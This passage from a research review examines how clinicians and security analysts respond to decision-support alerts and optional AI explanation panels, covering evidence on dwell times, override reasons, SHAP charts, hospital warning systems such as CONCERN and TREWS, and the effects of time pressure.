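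The time people spend on an alert falls as they get used to it. During the Duke study, some outpatient clinicians began receiving a pop-up about uncontrolled blood pressure that required them to choose an explanation or a planned response. The median dwell time was 10 seconds in the first two months, then fell to 6 seconds in the third month and stayed there for the rest of the study. This quick drop to a stable level looks more like clinicians learning the text and the menu, with roughly 6 seconds needed to make a choice. If they had become steadily less willing to engage with the alert, the time might have kept falling. The stable level could also mean that they had settled on one answer that they clicked every time.

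The drug-interaction alerts at the children's hospital show a similar difference. The ten most frequent interactions made up a third of all alerts and had a median dwell time of 7 seconds, compared with 11 seconds for interactions that came up only once. Doctors may have closed the frequent alerts sooner because they already knew the interactions well or because they were tired of seeing them.

Accuracy could help separate these explanations, because people who close alerts without taking them in should make more mistakes. Baysari and colleagues measured accuracy in their laboratory experiment with 127 university students. In the final phase, the students all prescribed the same 20 drugs and saw the same ten alerts, half of which pointed to a real error. Students who had seen few alerts in the earlier phase kept these open for a median of 15.6 seconds. Those who had seen many kept them open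 for 10.2 seconds and were about as accurate, with 86 percent correct responses against 87 percent. Across all the students, how long an alert stayed open was not associated with a correct response.

Overriding every alert would have produced a score of about 50 percent, so the faster students were still using the alerts. They had apparently learned to find the relevant part more quickly. But students were better at overriding irrelevant alerts than at canceling wrong orders, which suggests some bias toward clicking through. The experiment also differed from clinical work in that the students had no patients waiting, and it provides little evidence about alerts closed after two seconds, since even the fast group typically took five times as long.

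Wang and colleagues tried to measure habit directly. They gave each physician a habit score that started at zero and changed after every catheter alert:

new score = old score + α × (action − old score)

The action is 1 if the physician dismissed the alert and 0 otherwise, and α sets how fast the habit forms. With α at 0.05, the first dismissal raises the habit score to 0.05 and the second raises it to just under 0.10. After 60 dismissals in a row, the score reaches 0.95. If the physician then answers an alert, it drops to about 0.91, so a single considered response weakens an established habit only slightly.

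When a physician's score was one standard deviation higher, the odds of dismissing the next alert were 64 to 81 percent higher, depending on the value of α. Physicians with higher scores were also more likely to dismiss the next alert within one second. The pattern held from interns to senior specialists, and it remained after the analysis adjusted for differences between individual physicians and for how many alerts each had already received for the patient.

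However, the formula is a running average of past dismissals, and these can predict future dismissals even when habit plays no part. A surgeon whose patients nearly all need their catheters for a week might consider each case and still dismiss every alert. Wang and colleagues do not claim to have shown that habit causes dismissal.

The pop-up's repetition is a good reason to doubt that most of the physicians were making a considered decision each time. It came back whenever a physician opened the patient's record, until somebody ordered the catheter's removal or gave a reason for keeping it. Judging by the times for menu answers at Duke, choosing a reason might take about 7 seconds, about as long as three dismissals of 2.4 seconds each. A physician who had already decided that the catheter should stay would therefore have saved time by giving a reason, which would have ended the interruptions.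 This applies less to a physician who was covering for a colleague and did not want to make the decision.

### The reasons doctors enter

A pharmacist may need a doctor's reason for overriding an alert to check the prescription. *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2007) examined 291,890 overrides at six US veterans' hospitals, mostly from the year beginning July 2003. About 72 percent involved interactions the veterans' health system classed as critical. For these, the software required the prescriber to type a reason, which went to the pharmacy with the order.

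For roughly 111,000 critical alerts, or 53 percent, the pharmacist received no reason. The software required a response but apparently accepted a press of the space bar or the enter key, so prescribers could meet the requirement without typing a word.

Pharmacists on the research team judged whether the typed reasons were useful. A useful reason had to show that the prescriber knew about the interaction and had taken steps to prevent harm. About 43 percent of the reasons typed for critical alerts met this standard, or 20 percent when blank responses were included. The most common answers included that the patient was already taking the combination and that someone was monitoring the patient. The pharmacists counted the first as useful only if the prescriber added that the patient had tolerated the drugs, because otherwise they would still have had to call and ask.

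If an order set off several warnings and at least one was critical, the software asked for a single typed comment and attached it to all of them. It could therefore record a sensible explanation of one interaction as the explanation for another that the prescriber had never considered.

A blank reply is weak evidence that the prescriber ignored the alert. Pharmacists at these hospitals could open the patient's full record, so some doctors may have seen no point in typing what was already there. Others may have taken the alert as advice to them and not realized that anyone else would read their reply.

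Menus of override reasons prevent blank answers, but the answers chosen are often just as uninformative. In the 2023 allergy data, the most common reason, chosen for 43 percent of overrides, was "Interaction noted, will take precautions". The alerts were about allergies, so the word "interaction" suggests that the hospital had reused a list written for a different kind of alert. Another 29 percent of the reasons were "Chart Review: No Action", and 15 percent were that the drug was essential and precautions would be taken. More than half of the overrides therefore included a promise to take precautions but didn't specify them.

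O'Sullivan and colleagues found the same weakness across their review. The most common reasons doctors gave for overriding an alert, such as "Will monitor", revealed little about why they had done so. Researchers could learn more from such an answer by checking whether the doctor then ordered the monitoring.

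## Explanation panels attached to machine-learning models

Most of the alerts covered so far, such as drug-interaction warnings, follow rules that fit in a sentence. A machine-learning model can combine hundreds of inputs into a score that no short rule explains, so developers often attach an explanation panel. Records from a cybersecurity team and two hospital warning systems give some idea of how often people look at more than the score.

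### How a feature-attribution chart works

Suppose a model estimates the chance that an email attachment is malicious. Its average estimate is 10 percent, but it gives 80 percent to a PDF that contains a script and came from outside the company. SHAP starts from the average, adds these two facts in every possible order, and records how far each one moves the estimate. The estimate would be 40 percent with only the script known and 20 percent with only the sender known.

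| Order | Points added by the script | Points added by the outside sender |
|---|---|---|
| Script first, then sender | 30 | 40 |
| Sender first, then script | 60 | 10 |
| Average | 45 | 25 |

The two averages add up to 70 percentage points, the gap between 10 and 80 percent. The chart shows them as bars, with the longer one at the top. A model with hundreds of inputs has far too many orders to try, so the software uses shortcuts such as TreeSHAP, a fast method for models built from decision trees.

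Other methods give different numbers for the same file. One replaces each input in turn with its average value and measures how much the estimate changes. For this file, replacing the script would lower the estimate by 60 points, and replacing the sender would lower it by 40. The ranking is the same, but the numbers add up to 100, so they are not shares of the 70-point gap.

The bars also do not show what causes the outcome. *A Global and Local SHAP-Driven Interpretable Framework for Early Hospital Admission Prediction* warns that SHAP values describe an input's contribution to the prediction, and that credit can shift between two closely related inputs from one patient to the next. A long bar for the script shows that it influenced the model's prediction, but the analyst still has to examine the file to find out whether the script is harmful.

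Hospital staff seem able to follow these charts with a little help. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026), staff in cardiovascular care liked the bars and colors, but several found the axis labels unclear until someone explained them. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (2026), a review of staff opinions, found that staff wanted inputs ordered by contribution but were confused by negative values, which a SHAP chart gives to every input that lowered the score. Researchers had asked these people for their opinions, but at work people first have to decide that the chart is worth opening.

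### A chart for security analysts

*Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2022) describes what happened when an eleven-person security team received such a chart. The researchers were from Sandia National Laboratories, a US Department of Energy laboratory. The team already used a model that classified PDFs and macros (small programs inside documents) as malicious, benign or uncertain. The analysts triaged alerts, deciding which to close and which to promote to an "event" for deeper investigation.

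The new panel used TreeSHAP to list the ten features that most influenced the classification. Red bars pointed right, toward malicious, and green bars pointed left, toward benign. The classification appeared in the incident tracking system, where the analysts did most of their work, but the panel was in a separate file-scanning program, inside a menu that they had to expand. The researchers expected this placement to limit use, so they held a one-day training session and made the panel more noticeable.

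The researchers also programmed the software to record clicks and mouse movements so they could study the analysts without interrupting them. They collected data for 36 days before the new panel arrived and 43 days afterward. Over both periods, the model triggered 2,834 alerts, and the analysts promoted 17 of them to events. Before the new panel arrived, the analysts opened an older explanation display in 2 of 9 events. Afterward, they opened the new panel in 2 of 8.

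There were too few events to compare these rates, 22 and 25 percent. The true rate in either period could be as low as 3 percent or as high as 60. In one of the eight later events, nobody opened the scanning program, so the analysts could have seen the panel's menu in at most seven.

The restriction to promoted events is a more serious problem. The researchers wanted the chart to help analysts decide whether to promote an alert, but their counts leave out the 2,817 alerts that the analysts did not promote. If an analyst opened the chart, saw that the model had reacted to something harmless, and closed the alert, the 2-in-8 figure would not include that opening. Nyre-Yu and colleagues write that users rarely interacted with the panel, which suggests that openings were uncommon for other alerts too, but they give no number.

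Analysts may have turned to the explanations in harder cases. All four events with an opened explanation lasted at least 48 minutes. Among the other 12 events with a recorded time, analysts closed half within 10 minutes. One of the four was also the only event in which the model's answer was "uncertain". However, analysts have more time to open an explanation during a long event, whatever its difficulty, and four events are too few to tell whether difficulty or time led them to do so.

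### Why the analysts did not need the chart

Some analysts said they had not used the panel because they had missed the training. Nyre-Yu and colleagues thought the nature of triage mattered more. An analyst wants to know whether a file is dangerous, and the model is only one of several detectors, which often contradict each other. Working out why one detector gave its answer can take longer than looking at the file itself or at data displays that the team had helped design. In an earlier paper on the project, *Considerations for Deploying xAI Tools in the Wild* (2021), the researchers had called it a "false premise" that understanding the model's reasoning would help with triage.

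They considered time pressure less important in this case, although it probably explains why only one of the eleven analysts completed a 16-question survey about trust and satisfaction. One response cannot show whether the panel changed anyone's trust. The 2021 abstract nevertheless states that the explanation tools increased trust, while the 2022 abstract says only that they were intended to.

The researchers also suggest that the analysts trusted the model enough not to investigate its reasons. The analysts' conclusions matched the model's in 15 of the 16 events where it gave a definite answer, and the exception was still under investigation. But analysts who ignored the model and relied on other evidence would also agree with it most of the time if it was accurate. With agreement this high, there were few chances for the chart to change a decision in these events, whether or not anyone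 opened it.

### The people who maintain the model

Unlike an analyst, who decides what to do about a file, a model maintainer decides whether to change the model and needs to know what it relied on. After the analysts showed little interest, Nyre-Yu and colleagues held hour-long interviews with three people who maintained the model or supported that work. The main maintainer looked for wrong predictions and borderline cases, determined whether each file was really malicious, and decided whether to add it to the training data. The interviews suggested that a chart could help maintainers see which features the model already used and think of new ones to add.

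All three wanted more information than the chart gave them, and said it should show how confident the model was in its classification. The chart showed only ten of the hundreds of features, so the visible bars did not add up to the full result. Feature names such as "pdf text keyword view" meant little to anyone who did not know how the developers had built the model. The chart also did not link a feature to the part of the file that had triggered it, so checking a bar meant leaving the chart and searching the file.

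These interviews are evidence only of interest in the chart, because the researchers report no log of how often maintainers used it. One of the three maintainers also worked as an analyst, so the two groups were not fully separate. Still, the main maintainer's comments show why someone should check the model. The maintainer trusted the analysts' decisions more than the model's, but the analysts tended to agree with the model. If analysts accept a wrong classification and the maintainer treats it as correct, the mistake can end up in the training data.

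A second cybersecurity project also suggests that what people can do with an explanation depends on their role. In *More Questions than Answers?*, Suh, Li and colleagues (2024) added explanations to a model that judged whether a file of Python code contained machine learning. The software used SHAP and LIME to highlight words that supported or contradicted the model's answer. LIME makes small changes to an input and fits a simple model to the results. One user asked whether the model should rely on words like "def" and "print", which appear in all sorts of Python programs. A developer could respond by retraining the model, but an analyst with a queue of files to check could only trust it less.

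Analysts found it burdensome to inspect the highlighted words in every file and wanted less disruptive summaries. SHAP sometimes marked a word as strongly supporting the answer while LIME marked the same word as contradicting it, which confused users. Some analysts also expected the explanations to correct the model's mistakes automatically. Suh and colleagues formed these impressions during demonstrations and had not yet run a formal evaluation, so they can't say how common these reactions were.

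### The CONCERN icon and its detail screen

CONCERN, a hospital warning system, predicts whether a patient's condition will worsen in the next 24 hours. It shows everyone the result, but users must double-click to see the explanation. Worried nurses check on patients more often and write more in the record, so the model uses signs of worry in the nurses' record-keeping. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* (2021) gives two examples of its inputs: entries made at uncommon times and scheduled drugs that a nurse withheld.

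The result appears as a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list, the first screen doctors and nurses see after logging in. The software updates the score every hour. Double-clicking the icon opens a screen with details of the prediction.

A doctor does not need an explanation to respond to a red icon by going to the bedside. The details could help the doctor decide what to ask there, such as why the nurse withheld a drug, but they cannot give a diagnosis because the model's inputs describe what nurses did and wrote. The patient's nurse may learn even less from the screen, having made many of the entries used to calculate the score.

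The system's log shows that 393 clinicians opened the detail screen 2,572 times, an average of about 6.5 each. Whether that is a lot depends on how many chances they had to open it. The obvious comparison is with the CONCERN trial, reported in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024). The trial randomly assigned 74 wards at four hospitals either to show the icon or to continue as usual. The analysis covered 33,024 hospital stays in the CONCERN group and 27,869 in the control group.

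Dividing 2,572 launches by 33,024 stays gives about 8 launches per 100 stays. This average is valid only if the log covers the full trial year at all four hospitals. If it covers less, the true rate is higher. The trial ran from October 2020 to October 2021 in one health system and from October 2021 to October 2022 in the other, so a log from a single calendar period could easily miss half of it.

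Even with complete coverage, this figure would not be an open rate. The average stay in the CONCERN group lasted 158 hours, and the score first appeared after 24, so there was time for more than 100 hourly updates. If each update counted as a separate offer of the explanation, the rate would be below 0.1 percent. Neither denominator is quite right, since a green icon gives a doctor little reason to look further. A fairer measure would be the share of changes to yellow or red after which someone opened the details.

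### What the CONCERN trial tested

Patients on wards with CONCERN had a 35.6 percent lower risk of dying in the hospital, with a confidence interval from 22 to 47 percent. There were 181 deaths in the CONCERN group and 265 in the smaller control group. Average stays were also shorter in the CONCERN group, at 158 hours compared with 173.

The trial counted a death only if it was the first serious event in a patient's stay, so it did not count deaths in intensive care after an unexpected transfer there. Such transfers were 25 percent more likely with CONCERN. Rossetti and colleagues regard the increase as a sign that staff acted earlier, which may well be right, but it also means the 35.6 percent figure leaves out some later deaths.

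The trial did not test the detail screen separately. Wards with CONCERN had both the icon and the screen, and control wards had neither, so the lower risk can be attributed only to the two together. Rossetti and colleagues suggest that showing the factors behind a score may help doctors understand a nurse's concern before the patient's vital signs change. To test this, they would need to compare wards that had only the icon with wards that had both.

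If the log covers the whole trial, staff opened the explanation screen for at most 8 percent of stays, so the explanation could not have directly affected most patients' care. It could still have affected the death rate, because fewer than 1 percent of patients in either group died. If doctors opened the screen mainly for the sickest patients, those stays could have included many of the cases where better information might have prevented a death.

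*Evaluating Equity in Usage and Effectiveness of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (2025) used the trial's log files to compare launches between groups of patients. Launches did not differ significantly by the patient's sex, race, ethnicity or main language, but the reduction in deaths was larger for patients whose main language was not English (58 percent). This is only weak evidence that much of the benefit came from the icon itself, because launches may have differed too little to detect or may have been more useful for some patients than for others.

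### Why evaluating an alert differs from reading its explanation

TREWS, a system that warns of sepsis, has a much higher recorded rate of use than the optional systems in the studies that Kouri and colleagues pooled, where average use was 34 percent. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and late treatment raises the risk of death. Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, studied the system at five hospitals in the Johns Hopkins network over two years. TREWS flagged 31,591 hospital visits. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 28,243 of them, or 89 percent, and did so within three hours for 73 percent.

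TREWS alerted clinicians with an icon in the record system, without interrupting them. Clicking the icon opened a page in the patient's chart where the clinician could confirm that the patient had sepsis, dismiss the alert or postpone the decision. The page also listed the measurements that the model had used, with a star beside the most important ones. The software chose which ones to star by replacing each value with the population average and calculating how much the predicted risk changed. It did not show clinicians the size of the change or a ranking.

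An evaluation records what a clinician believes about the patient. A doctor who has just examined someone with a fever, low blood pressure and new confusion can confirm sepsis without looking at the stars. Evaluations show that someone opened the page, because clinicians entered them there. The 89 percent is therefore good evidence that the explanation was on the page during most responses, but it doesn't measure how often clinicians read it. It also leaves out anyone who read the page and then treated the patient without entering an evaluation.

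The three systems' logs count different actions, so their rates cannot be ranked.

| System | What users see before opening anything | What the reported figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia panel | Classification of a file | Promoted events in which an analyst opened the explanation | 2 of 8 |
| CONCERN | Colored icon | Launches of the detail screen | 2,572, with no agreed denominator |
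| TREWS | Alert icon | Alerts for which a clinician entered a judgment about sepsis | 28,243 of 31,591 |

Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38 percent of the alerts they evaluated. Among patients whom the researchers later classed as having had sepsis and who received a substantial course of antibiotics, clinicians evaluated 2,463 alerts within three hours and dismissed 712 of them. They were more likely to dismiss an alert when the patient lacked typical symptoms. A list of suspicious measurements could be most useful for these patients, but the evaluations do not show whether the clinicians who dismissed the alerts had looked at the list.

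For patients with sepsis, the adjusted median time to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did. This difference cannot isolate the effect of the alert, let alone that of the stars, because a clinician who confirms sepsis already believes the patient has it and so has a reason to order antibiotics. Two of the researchers and Johns Hopkins University were entitled to income from licensing the technology to Bayesian Health, which one of the two founded.

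### What clinicians said about the TREWS explanations

Interviews with TREWS users suggest that many evaluated alerts without studying the starred measurements. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 13 physicians and 7 nurses at one of the hospitals and found that competing demands on clinicians' time limited their use of advanced features such as the measures of importance. They do not report how many of the 20 had looked at the stars, or how often.

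None of the clinicians fully understood the TREWS model. Some thought it checked whether measurements had crossed fixed thresholds, as the hospital's previous sepsis alert had done. They did not expect understanding how it reached a result in a particular case to change their decisions. One physician thought it was enough to know that TREWS was a machine-learning tool that "does data mining".

Clinicians had other grounds for trusting TREWS. They had watched it work on different kinds of patients, heard colleagues recommend it, and seen descriptions of how the developers had tested it. They could also examine the patient themselves. TREWS alerted them only after a sign of organ damage appeared, so there was usually something for them to find.

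All the clinicians interviewed preferred TREWS to the old alert, which one physician called "irritating" because it kept prompting for the same blood test. However, they had all used TREWS for at least six months and had agreed to be interviewed, so they may have viewed it more favorably than the staff as a whole. People who distrusted the model might have had more use for an explanation, or might have stopped opening the page.

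Experience may also explain some of the indifference. Rahman (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care. They valued explanations in complex or unfamiliar cases and for building initial trust, but expected to need them less as they got to know a tool. One senior nurse thought that junior staff needed explanations most. If this is right, the clinicians interviewed after six months with TREWS had already passed the stage when explanations matter most. The Sandia analysts had also been using their model before they got the new chart.

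The Australian clinicians were not very worried when two explanation methods gave different reasons for the same alert, as long as the alert was correct. This contrasts with the confusion that Suh and colleagues observed. But the Australian clinicians were describing what they would do in prepared cases where the prediction was right. With a real patient, they would not yet know whether the prediction was right, and conflicting reasons might worry them more.

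### When half the users view the explanations

More users regularly read the explanations in a tool for planning nurses' shifts. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports that 82 of 156 nurses (52.6 percent) regularly viewed the optional SHAP explanations. The hospital had given staff an hour of training on the tool, and the researchers think this helped. It may also matter that the schedules affected the nurses themselves. A nurse assigned to work on a holiday has a personal reason to ask why, and has more time to read the explanation than a doctor treating a patient with sepsis.

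The 52.6 percent is a share of people, so it cannot be compared directly with the share of events in which the Sandia analysts opened a chart. A nurse could be a regular viewer and still skip most explanations. Nurses who viewed them more often were more satisfied (a correlation of 0.46), but satisfied nurses may have been more willing to look. The researchers did not test whether anyone understood the charts.

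Many developers publish explanations without studying their use. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (2026), a review of models for intensive-care patients with sepsis, found 64 studies that reported some method of explaining the model, most often SHAP. Few of these studies connected the explanations to clinicians' actions or to the model's use in practice. Most used the methods to rank inputs across all patients, which can help a developer check a model but does not tell a doctor why one patient's score is high.

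Suh and colleagues proposed letting users question a language model about a classifier's output instead of giving them another chart. An analyst could then ask about the one thing that seemed odd, and researchers could learn from the written questions what the analyst wanted to know, which they cannot learn from clicks on a panel. They warn that the language model may invent a plausible reason for a decision when it has no access to how the classifier made it.

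## What time pressure does

Lack of time is an obvious explanation for unread advice, and 60 percent of the GPs who answered the NHGDoc questionnaire mentioned it. It can mean at least three things: a deadline on the decision, a queue of waiting work, or an interruption of another task. These affect reading in different ways, and a busy hospital ward often has all three at once.

### Deadlines, queues and interruptions

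A trauma team treating a child who is losing blood may have a few minutes to decide on a transfusion. An explanation that appears after the team has decided is useless, however short it is. If it appears earlier, while the team is waiting for a test result, reading it may not delay the decision.

Every second spent on one case in a queue delays all the others, even when no single decision has a time limit. If five patients are waiting, a doctor who spends eight seconds on an alert adds 40 seconds to their combined wait. A security analyst with a list of files to check is in a similar position, although the Sandia researchers thought time pressure mattered less to their analysts than the nature of triage.

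An interruption can take more time than the seconds the alert is on the screen, because the person then has to pick up the original task again. Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018), in *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, interviewed prescribers at a London hospital where the same pop-up appeared with every drug they ordered. The order went through only if the prescriber completed an assessment of the patient's risk of blood clots or selected an override. One prescriber, entering many drugs, had clicked through without selecting the override and found out that the order had not gone through only when a colleague asked why the patient's potassium replacement was missing.

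### The effort account

In *Explanations from intelligent systems*, a 1999 review of studies mostly of rule-based expert systems, Gregor and Benbasat concluded that people will not use an explanation if getting it takes "too much" effort. People do want explanations when something looks wrong, when they are trying to learn, or when they lack a particular piece of knowledge the task requires.

This effort account can be written as a rule. Open the details if

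p × V > c

where p is the chance that the details will change the decision, V is the value of that change, and c is the cost of the time spent reading. Suppose a doctor puts the chance that an alert's rationale will change a prescription at 1 in 200, and thinks that avoiding the error would save an hour of work later. One two-hundredth of an hour is 18 seconds, so a rationale that takes 8 seconds to read is worth opening. If the same alert has been irrelevant many times and the doctor now puts the chance at 1 in 2,000, the rationale is worth less than 2 seconds. Counting the harm to the patient as well would make V larger and justify more reading.

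Queues and interruptions raise c. A deadline works differently, since p falls to zero once it is too late to change the decision.

Nobody does this calculation for each pop-up, and p is a guess because the person has to decide whether to open the details before seeing them. The guess can stay wrong for a long time, because a doctor who never opens a rationale doesn't find out what it would have changed.

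Assuming a suitable value of p makes the rule fit almost any behavior, so a test has to vary the rule's terms. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, did this in five experiments with 731 people, who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people accepted the AI's wrong answers just as often with an explanation as without one. In harder mazes, which took much more effort to solve alone, explanations reduced this error. Explanations also helped more when they were easier to check, and people accepted fewer wrong answers when correct ones paid more. The experiments measured whether people caught mistakes, which is only indirect evidence of whether they read the explanations.

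*Explanations from knowledge-based systems and cooperative problem solving* (2001) provides more direct evidence from a field experiment with 41 users of a working system for personal financial planning. They used explanations more when a problem required them to contribute to the solution. Those who used more explanations also solved problems better, though this may be because good problem solvers ask for more explanations.

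### Reading alerts on ward rounds

On a hospital ward round, a team of doctors moves from bed to bed, usually led by a senior doctor. Baysari, Westbrook and colleagues shadowed 14 such teams, 46 doctors in all, at one Australian hospital for *The influence of computerized decision support on prescribing during ward-rounds* (2011). The senior doctors strongly influenced prescribing decisions but rarely used the computer. Junior doctors typed most of the orders, nearly always ignored the alerts, and never mentioned them to anyone else on the round.

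According to a HealthExec news report that quotes the *JAMIA* paper, the teams entered 96 medication orders, of which 48 percent triggered at least one alert, and the prescribers read only 17 percent of the alerts. Some senior doctors called out orders from the bedside to a junior doctor at a computer in the hallway.

There are two possible reasons for the low figure under the effort account. The round was moving on, so it was hard to stop and read. The junior doctor was also typing somebody else's decision, and changing it would have meant raising it with a senior colleague, so reading was less likely to change anything.

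Observations of junior doctors working in the evening help separate the two. Jaensch, Baysari and colleagues (2013), in *Junior doctors' prescribing work after-hours and the impact of computerized decision support*, followed 12 of them at a Sydney teaching hospital for 65 hours, between 4:30 and 10:30 p.m. The doctors read 78 percent of 113 alerts. Yet they, too, were mostly entering other people's decisions, copying 78 percent of their 306 orders from the emergency department's paper charts. They read a similar share of alerts whether they were copying an order or making their own decision.

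Typing someone else's decision therefore can't fully explain the low figure on ward rounds. Having a senior doctor present and a team waiting to move on seem more important, although the studies can't show which of these two matters more. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because observers had to judge whether a doctor had read an alert, and the two studies may have used different standards.

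The evening doctors changed an order in response to only 6 of the 113 alerts, or about 1 in 15 of those they read. If each alert took 8 seconds, the median for drug-interaction alerts at the children's hospital that McDaniel and colleagues studied, the doctors spent about 12 minutes reading, or two minutes for every changed order. Preventing a serious error would justify that time, but Jaensch and colleagues suspect that the alerts were often not clinically relevant.

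Bell and colleagues compared ward rounds with other prescribing in one hospital. They watched 18 prescribers on three heart wards for five weekdays each and recorded 119 alerts, which were either notices that an antibiotic was due for review or the pop-up about blood clots.

| Alert | Overridden on ward rounds | Overridden at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic review | 31 of 41 (76%) | 26 of 44 (59%) |
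| Blood-clot risk assessment | 14 of 15 (93%) | 6 of 19 (32%) |
| Both | 45 of 56 (80%) | 32 of 63 (51%) |

The paper's abstract gives an overall override rate of 69 percent for 199 alerts, but these counts add up to 77 overrides in 119 alerts, or 65 percent.

Much of the difference between 80 and 51 percent comes from the hospital's routine rather than from hurry. When Bell and colleagues analyzed the two kinds of alert separately, only the blood-clot alert showed a statistically significant difference. It called for an assessment that junior doctors normally completed in the afternoon, and they did not have time to do it before the round reached the next patient. Overriding the alert in the morning could therefore mean postponing the assessment rather than rejecting it. Reviewing antibiotics was already part of the round, and the gap for that alert was much smaller.

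The people responding to the alerts also differed. Two of the 18 prescribers were nurses, and they never overrode an alert. The difference between doctors and nurses was significant at first, but not once the analysis accounted for whether the alert came during a round. The effect of the round remained significant (p = 0.03), but with only two nurses the analysis could not separate the two influences well. The same junior doctor carried out a senior's decisions on the round and had more say afterward.

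These are counts of overrides, so they don't show whether prescribers also read less on rounds.

### Experiments with a timer

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) varied the time pressure while keeping the task and people's roles the same. Members of the public played a game in which they chose medicines for sick aliens by following written rules. In the larger of two experiments, 316 people played for 20 minutes. Some got an AI recommendation with each puzzle, along with a one-line reason they could check against the rules. The recommendation was the best medicine 60 percent of the time, the second best 20 percent of the time and wrong 20 percent of the time.

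The researchers randomly assigned people to play with or without two on-screen timers, one counting down the 20 minutes and the other a recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. Among people who saw the recommendation from the start of each puzzle, those with timers took an average of 41 seconds, compared with 76 seconds for those without. Those with timers also accepted 59 percent of the wrong or second-best recommendations, compared with 41 percent for those without. This suggests that people with timers checked the AI's advice less, although the experiment did not measure whether they read the reason.

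Timers had a smaller effect on people who had to give their own answer before seeing the recommendation. Their average time fell from 79 to 55 seconds, and the share of wrong or second-best recommendations they accepted rose from 36 to 44 percent.

A clock on the screen was enough to make people work much faster, even though both groups had 20 minutes and nobody had to answer within 60 seconds. The people with timers may have felt more hurried, or they may have noticed how slowly they were going.

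Checking less was also a good strategy in this game. A player scored 1 for the best medicine and 0.5 for the second best. Among people who saw the recommendation from the start, timers lowered the average score per puzzle only from 0.77 to 0.74, while raising the points earned per minute from about 0.6 to 1.1. The gain in speed easily outweighed the extra mistakes because a wrong medicine harmed no one and lost the player at most one point, whereas a hospital would be less willing to accept more mistakes in exchange for speed.

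In the other experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers, and the timers did not significantly increase their acceptance of bad recommendations. But people who had worked with timers stayed fast after the timers disappeared. If doctors behaved the same way, those who learned to click past alerts on a hectic round would also do so on a quiet afternoon. Any such carryover seems limited, since the doctors observed in Sydney and London read more alerts in the evening and acted on more of them outside rounds.

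People who are told to hurry do not necessarily dismiss alerts in two seconds. In the laboratory experiment by Baysari and colleagues, students were told to prescribe as quickly as possible, but even the fastest group typically took about 10 seconds per alert. However, the students had no patients waiting.

### Simulated emergencies

Most of the people in these experiments had no medical training, but Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested 35 surgeons, emergency doctors and other clinicians with online simulations of injured children arriving at a hospital. In each of 12 cases, the clinician listened to a report lasting about a minute and a half and decided whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The deadline was 30 seconds after the report ended, and a clock counted down to it.

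In half the cases, a display collected the patient's information as the report went on and added the AI's recommendations at the end. A recommendation was due for 408 decisions. In 134 of them (33 percent), the clinician answered and moved on to the next case before it appeared.

The deadline itself was rarely the problem, since clinicians ran out of time before answering in only eight of the experiment's 816 decisions. By the time the report reached the findings of the physical examination, they had already chosen a first answer in about half of the decisions, and they changed their answers in only 11 percent. Shorter text would not have helped with the 134 recommendations that came too late. Showing them sooner might have, but an earlier recommendation would have to rely on less information and so might be wrong more often.

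The recommendations were useful despite the delay. Clinicians' odds of making a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the full display as with no AI support, and the display did not measurably slow them down. Showing patient information without recommendations had no clear effect on accuracy. Clinicians worked through recorded cases on a website, and each case ended when they moved on. In a real emergency, the clinician would stay with the child and could still see advice that arrived late.

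Mastrianni and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments in which people short of time tended to stay with whatever came first, whether that was the AI's prediction or their own decision. In one, by Rastogi and colleagues, people saw an AI prediction at the start and were better at moving away from a wrong one when they had more time. In the other, by Cao and colleagues, people made their own decision first and were more willing to accept the AI's advice when they had more time. If an explanation appears after a doctor has reached a conclusion, a deadline therefore leaves the doctor less time to read it and makes them less likely to change course.

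In *Visual explanations for polyp detection*, Hicks, Storås and colleagues (2022) surveyed 54 people in medicine about software that finds growths in images of the bowel. Most wanted to see explanations both during the procedure and afterward. They saw still images in an online survey, so their answers don't show whether they would look at explanations during a real examination.

### How many seconds an explanation takes

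In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) measured the time directly. In an online simulation, 85 doctors and medical students each judged 80 chest X-rays with advice from an AI. Each person saw 20 with no explanation, 20 with a heat map of the areas that influenced the model, 20 with a written explanation, and 20 with both. The last column shows how much time the extra seconds would add over a 40-case shift.

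| Explanation | Mean time per X-ray | Extra time per X-ray | Extra time for 40 X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 s | | |
| Heat map | 39.6 s | 3.6 s | 2 min 24 s |
| Text | 42.8 s | 6.8 s | 4 min 32 s |
| Heat map and text | 43.1 s | 7.1 s | 4 min 44 s |

Even the slowest version would take about 1 percent of an eight-hour shift. The participants had good reason to look at the explanations, because the researchers asked them to rate how useful each one was and doubled the pay of the top fifth of performers. The extra seconds measure reading time only roughly, though, because an explanation could also have shortened a participant's search of the image, or lengthened it by drawing attention to something new.

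How much an explanation slows people down depends on its form. Heat maps added about half as much time as text in this experiment. *Less or More* (2025), a study of recommendations from a language model on very small devices, found that always-visible explanations in unstructured text delayed people's choices 2.4 times as much as structured ones. Short or structured explanations are quicker to read, but they save only a few seconds each time.

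Under the decision rule, whether an explanation is worth 7.1 seconds depends far more on how often reading it corrects a decision than on the number of seconds. If it corrected one decision in 100, doctors would spend about 12 minutes reading per correction, which most would probably accept to catch a missed pneumonia. If it corrected one in 10,000, they would spend about 20 hours per correction, and skipping the explanation would be sensible even for a doctor with no patients waiting.

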